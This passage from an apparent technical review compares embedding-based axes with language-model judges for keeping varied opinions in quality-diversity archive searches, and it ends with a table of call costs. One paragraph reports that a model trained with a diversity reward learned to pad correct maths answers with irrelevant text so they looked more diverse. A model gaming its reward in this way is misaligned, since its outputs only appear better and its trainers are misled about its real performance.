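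On the arm task, AURORA's searches reached more than half of the positions but kept only about a fifth, because their axes treated different tip positions as duplicates. In the maze, the axes learned in four rounds guided the search almost as well as the true ones, but the final archive kept only about half of what the search had found. An embedding search on assisted dying could discard answers that oppose it in the same way. Labelling a sample of the discarded answers would show whether the search generated opposing answers and discarded them or never generated them.

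The comparison may understate AURORA's performance. All the methods used a fixed grid, while the archive that Grillotti and Cully designed for AURORA adjusts a distance threshold to suit the learned space. In the maze, both AURORA and the comparison method learned a rotated version of the floor plan, and Ding and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how well each captured its scale. A fixed grid wastes cells when the learned map is stretched in the wrong places. The maze search also used only 200 comparisons, while the arm search used 1,000, which might partly explain the weaker result.

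The larger problem is that Ding and colleagues simulated the answers to these comparisons from the true positions instead of asking people, so the method received noiseless information about the same axes later used to score it. When they flipped 5% of the answers on the arm task, the final archive's coverage hardly changed, at 58.7%. It fell to 47.2% with 10% flipped and to 37.9% with 20% flipped, which is still well above AURORA's coverage. People comparing opinions could easily be wrong about 11% of the time, which is each person's error rate if two people agree on 80% of comparisons and make independent mistakes.

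On the arm task, the QD score correlated strongly with the projection's accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Low accuracy on these therefore suggests collecting more comparisons before running a long search.

In a third experiment, on generated images, Ding and colleagues used a model trained on people's similarity judgments to answer 10,000 comparisons. In a blind study, participants judged the resulting images more diverse than a baseline's in 66.7% of responses and chose the baseline's in 24.8%. None of the three experiments searched for texts, but this one shows that a model can answer the comparisons if it is first trained on people's judgments.

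### Learned and named axes together

Guo and colleagues compared learned axes, named axes and a mixture of the two while searching for varied programs that solve the same coding problem. Over 30 runs, the search with only the two embedding coordinates had an average QD score of 21.4 and a coverage of 34%. The figures were 19.2 and 31% with only named features, and 26.3 and 41% with both.

The account of the experiment doesn't include which grid was used to score each variant, so this result may be weaker evidence for mixing the two than it looks. If each search was scored on the axes that steered it, 34% and 41% are shares of different spaces, and the mixed search's space may simply have been easier to fill. Scoring every variant on a common grid of human-labelled solution strategies would show whether mixing helped.

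The scores are also hard to interpret. The archive had 1,024 cells, so 41% coverage means it held about 420 programs. Quality was 1 for a program that passed its tests and 0 for one that failed. A QD score of 26.3 would then mean that about 6% of the stored programs worked, unless the score was scaled.

The named features also came from software rather than a judge. It counted the lines and independent paths in each program, and used patterns in the code to label the program as using loops, recursion, a functional style or library functions. A manual check of 200 programs found this last label correct 93.5% of the time. No similarly mechanical method exists for identifying the grounds of an opinion. The result therefore supports adding reliable named features to an embedding, but a stance judge's scores would first have to be shown to be reliable.

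Guo and colleagues also report a 41% higher QD score than QDAIF on both code and creative writing. But besides changing the axes, their system evolved numerical prompts that steer the writing model. Without that evolution, its score on code fell from 26.3 to 22.1, still above QDAIF's 18.6.

Their most useful comparison used a measure that was independent of both grids. They used each archive to generate test inputs for 50 new functions and counted the unusual cases, such as empty inputs, that the programs exercised. Their archives reached an average of 4.2 such cases per function, compared with 3.1 for QDAIF's. An equivalent for contested questions would be to ask readers how many arguments in an archive they hadn't thought of.

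### The same texts measured both ways

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured the variety of the same outputs with embeddings and with a judge, though they didn't run an archive search. They studied why training on human preferences makes language models repetitive. In their analysis, if 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% another, standard training with a typical setting can produce a model that gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

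One study sampled 16 responses to each of 500 chat prompts at increasing temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. As it rose, the average embedding distance between responses kept growing. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of content diversity also rose at first, but fell at the highest temperatures because many responses had turned into nonsense. Embedding distance didn't fall with them, because two different pieces of nonsense still lie far apart.

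The results also depended on what the judge was asked. When the same model rated how much responses disagreed logically, its ratings kept rising with temperature, as embedding distance did. A search that uses a judge can therefore still count nonsense as variety.

Slocum and colleagues also used the judge on political statements. Models gave 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements, and the judge placed every response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The scale had no label for neutral or unreadable answers. One response to the claim that class divides people more than nationality does starts out readable but turns into fragments of code, names and foreign words, and the judge marked it "Strongly Agree".

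In an archive, that response could fill an empty cell for strong agreement and stay there until the search found a better one for the same cell. A search with either kind of axis therefore needs a minimum quality for texts entering an empty cell.

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for quality plus a reward for responses with dissimilar embeddings. When the quality reward for mathematics depended only on the final answer, the model learned to exploit the diversity reward by solving the problem and then adding irrelevant text, which made its responses look more diverse. Chen and colleagues then switched to scoring quality with a reward model. In the same way, an answer on assisted dying could reach a new embedding cell by ending with a paragraph about gardening. Embedding only the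 extracted opinion would remove this loophole.

None of the experiments above compares embedding axes with judge-scored stances in an archive search on a contested political or moral question. The search for opinions on plant-based food comes closest, but its axis was sentiment, its topic was only mildly contested, and its result was mainly about quality.

### Ways to use both in one search

Embeddings are weak at telling sides apart, and a stance label ignores everything else in an answer. This suggests having a language-model judge assign each answer to a stance cell and using embeddings only to compare answers within that cell. Each cell would hold several answers. For a new answer that meets the minimum quality, the search could apply AURORA's distance threshold to the cosine distance between its embedding and the nearest one in the same cell. When a cell is full, the search would remove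 the lower-quality answer of the closest pair.

A3 and A4 could then both stay in the cell for answers that would let nobody have help to die. The search would never measure A1's distance from A3, so their similar wording would do no harm. Five cells of seven texts each would hold 35 texts, as many as the grid of stances and grounds, and nobody would need to list the grounds first. However, an empty place inside a cell would have no name, so a reader couldn't tell which argument was missing. The search might also keep both A1 and A2 as different arguments when they make the same argument in different words. None of the studies above tested this design, and it seems well worth trying.

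The novelty rule uses the distance to the nearest stored text because maximising the average distance can favour duplicates. For example, if a cell holds two pairs of texts, with identical embeddings within each pair and opposite embeddings between pairs, the average cosine distance over all six pairings is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. Four texts with embeddings at right angles to each other average only 1, so maximising the average would favour two arguments written twice over four different ones.

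Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With quality as the only reward, 97 of 100 recommendations were Tokyo. With a reward for average distance, 85 were New Orleans or Asheville. They then tried rewarding the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is 0 if any two texts have the same embedding and 1 if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other. The model recommended 11 different cities, but 45 of the 100 recommendations were Budapest.

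Another option is to include stance in Guo and colleagues' weighted distance, but the weights need care. Suppose all coordinates run from 0 to 1 and the learned part keeps its original weight of 0.6. If A1 and A3 differ by 0.1 in the learned part and by 1 in stance, their distance is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 1^2} \approx 0.64$. If A1 and A2 differ by 0.9 in the learned part and agree in stance, their distance is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.9^2} \approx 0.70$. The paraphrase, A2, is still further from A1 than the reversal, A3. Using separate cells for each stance avoids this problem whatever the weights are.

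A judge could also supply the comparisons for Ding and colleagues' method by choosing which of two answers is closer in position to a third. The projection could then pick up differences in grounds that nobody had named, as long as the judge is prompted to ignore wording. However, the results with flipped answers suggest that getting even 10% of the comparisons wrong would noticeably harm the method.

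Using embeddings to discard near-duplicates before the judge sees them would reduce the number of judge calls. But if A1 is in the archive, the filter might discard A3, which takes the other side, before the judge can score its stance.

### Calls and cost

Guo and colleagues estimated the cost of 500 evaluations on code at GPT-4 prices. Plain sampling came to 500 calls and $7.80, QDAIF to 620 calls and $10.54, and their own system to 590 calls and $10.03. The last two call counts look too low, because a judge that places every program needs 500 calls on top of the 500 that write the programs. Their system also makes nine extra calls for each targeted change to a prompt, and it makes such changes 35% of the time, which would add about 1,575 calls.

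The table shows the number of calls needed to search directly on opinions, assuming 500 new answers. Each answer takes one call to write and one to score for quality.

| Design | Calls to place the answers | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embedding map on whole answers | 0 | 1,000 |
| Frozen embedding map on extracted opinions | 500 | 1,500 |
| Projection fitted to 300 judge labels | 300 | 1,300 |
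| Projection fitted to 1,000 judge comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Judge labels stance and ground in one call | 500 | 1,500 |
| Judge with three votes per answer | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Stance cells with embedding novelty inside | 500 | 1,500 |

The last design needs no more calls than the judge alone, because the call that returns the stance can also return the one-sentence opinion to embed. Embedding adds very little time. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, it raised the time per step from 41.0 to 41.5 seconds for instruction-following, and steps with embeddings were slightly faster on two of the four tasks. A fitted projection saves more calls if a later search uses the same question.

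The plain-sampling figure implies roughly 1.6 cents per call, so 500 extra judgments would cost about $8, which hardly matters for a single search. Comparing the methods fairly would take more effort, because people would have to label the texts. With five runs of each method and 35 texts per archive, two people labelling every text would produce 700 labels, which would take nearly 12 hours in total at a minute each.
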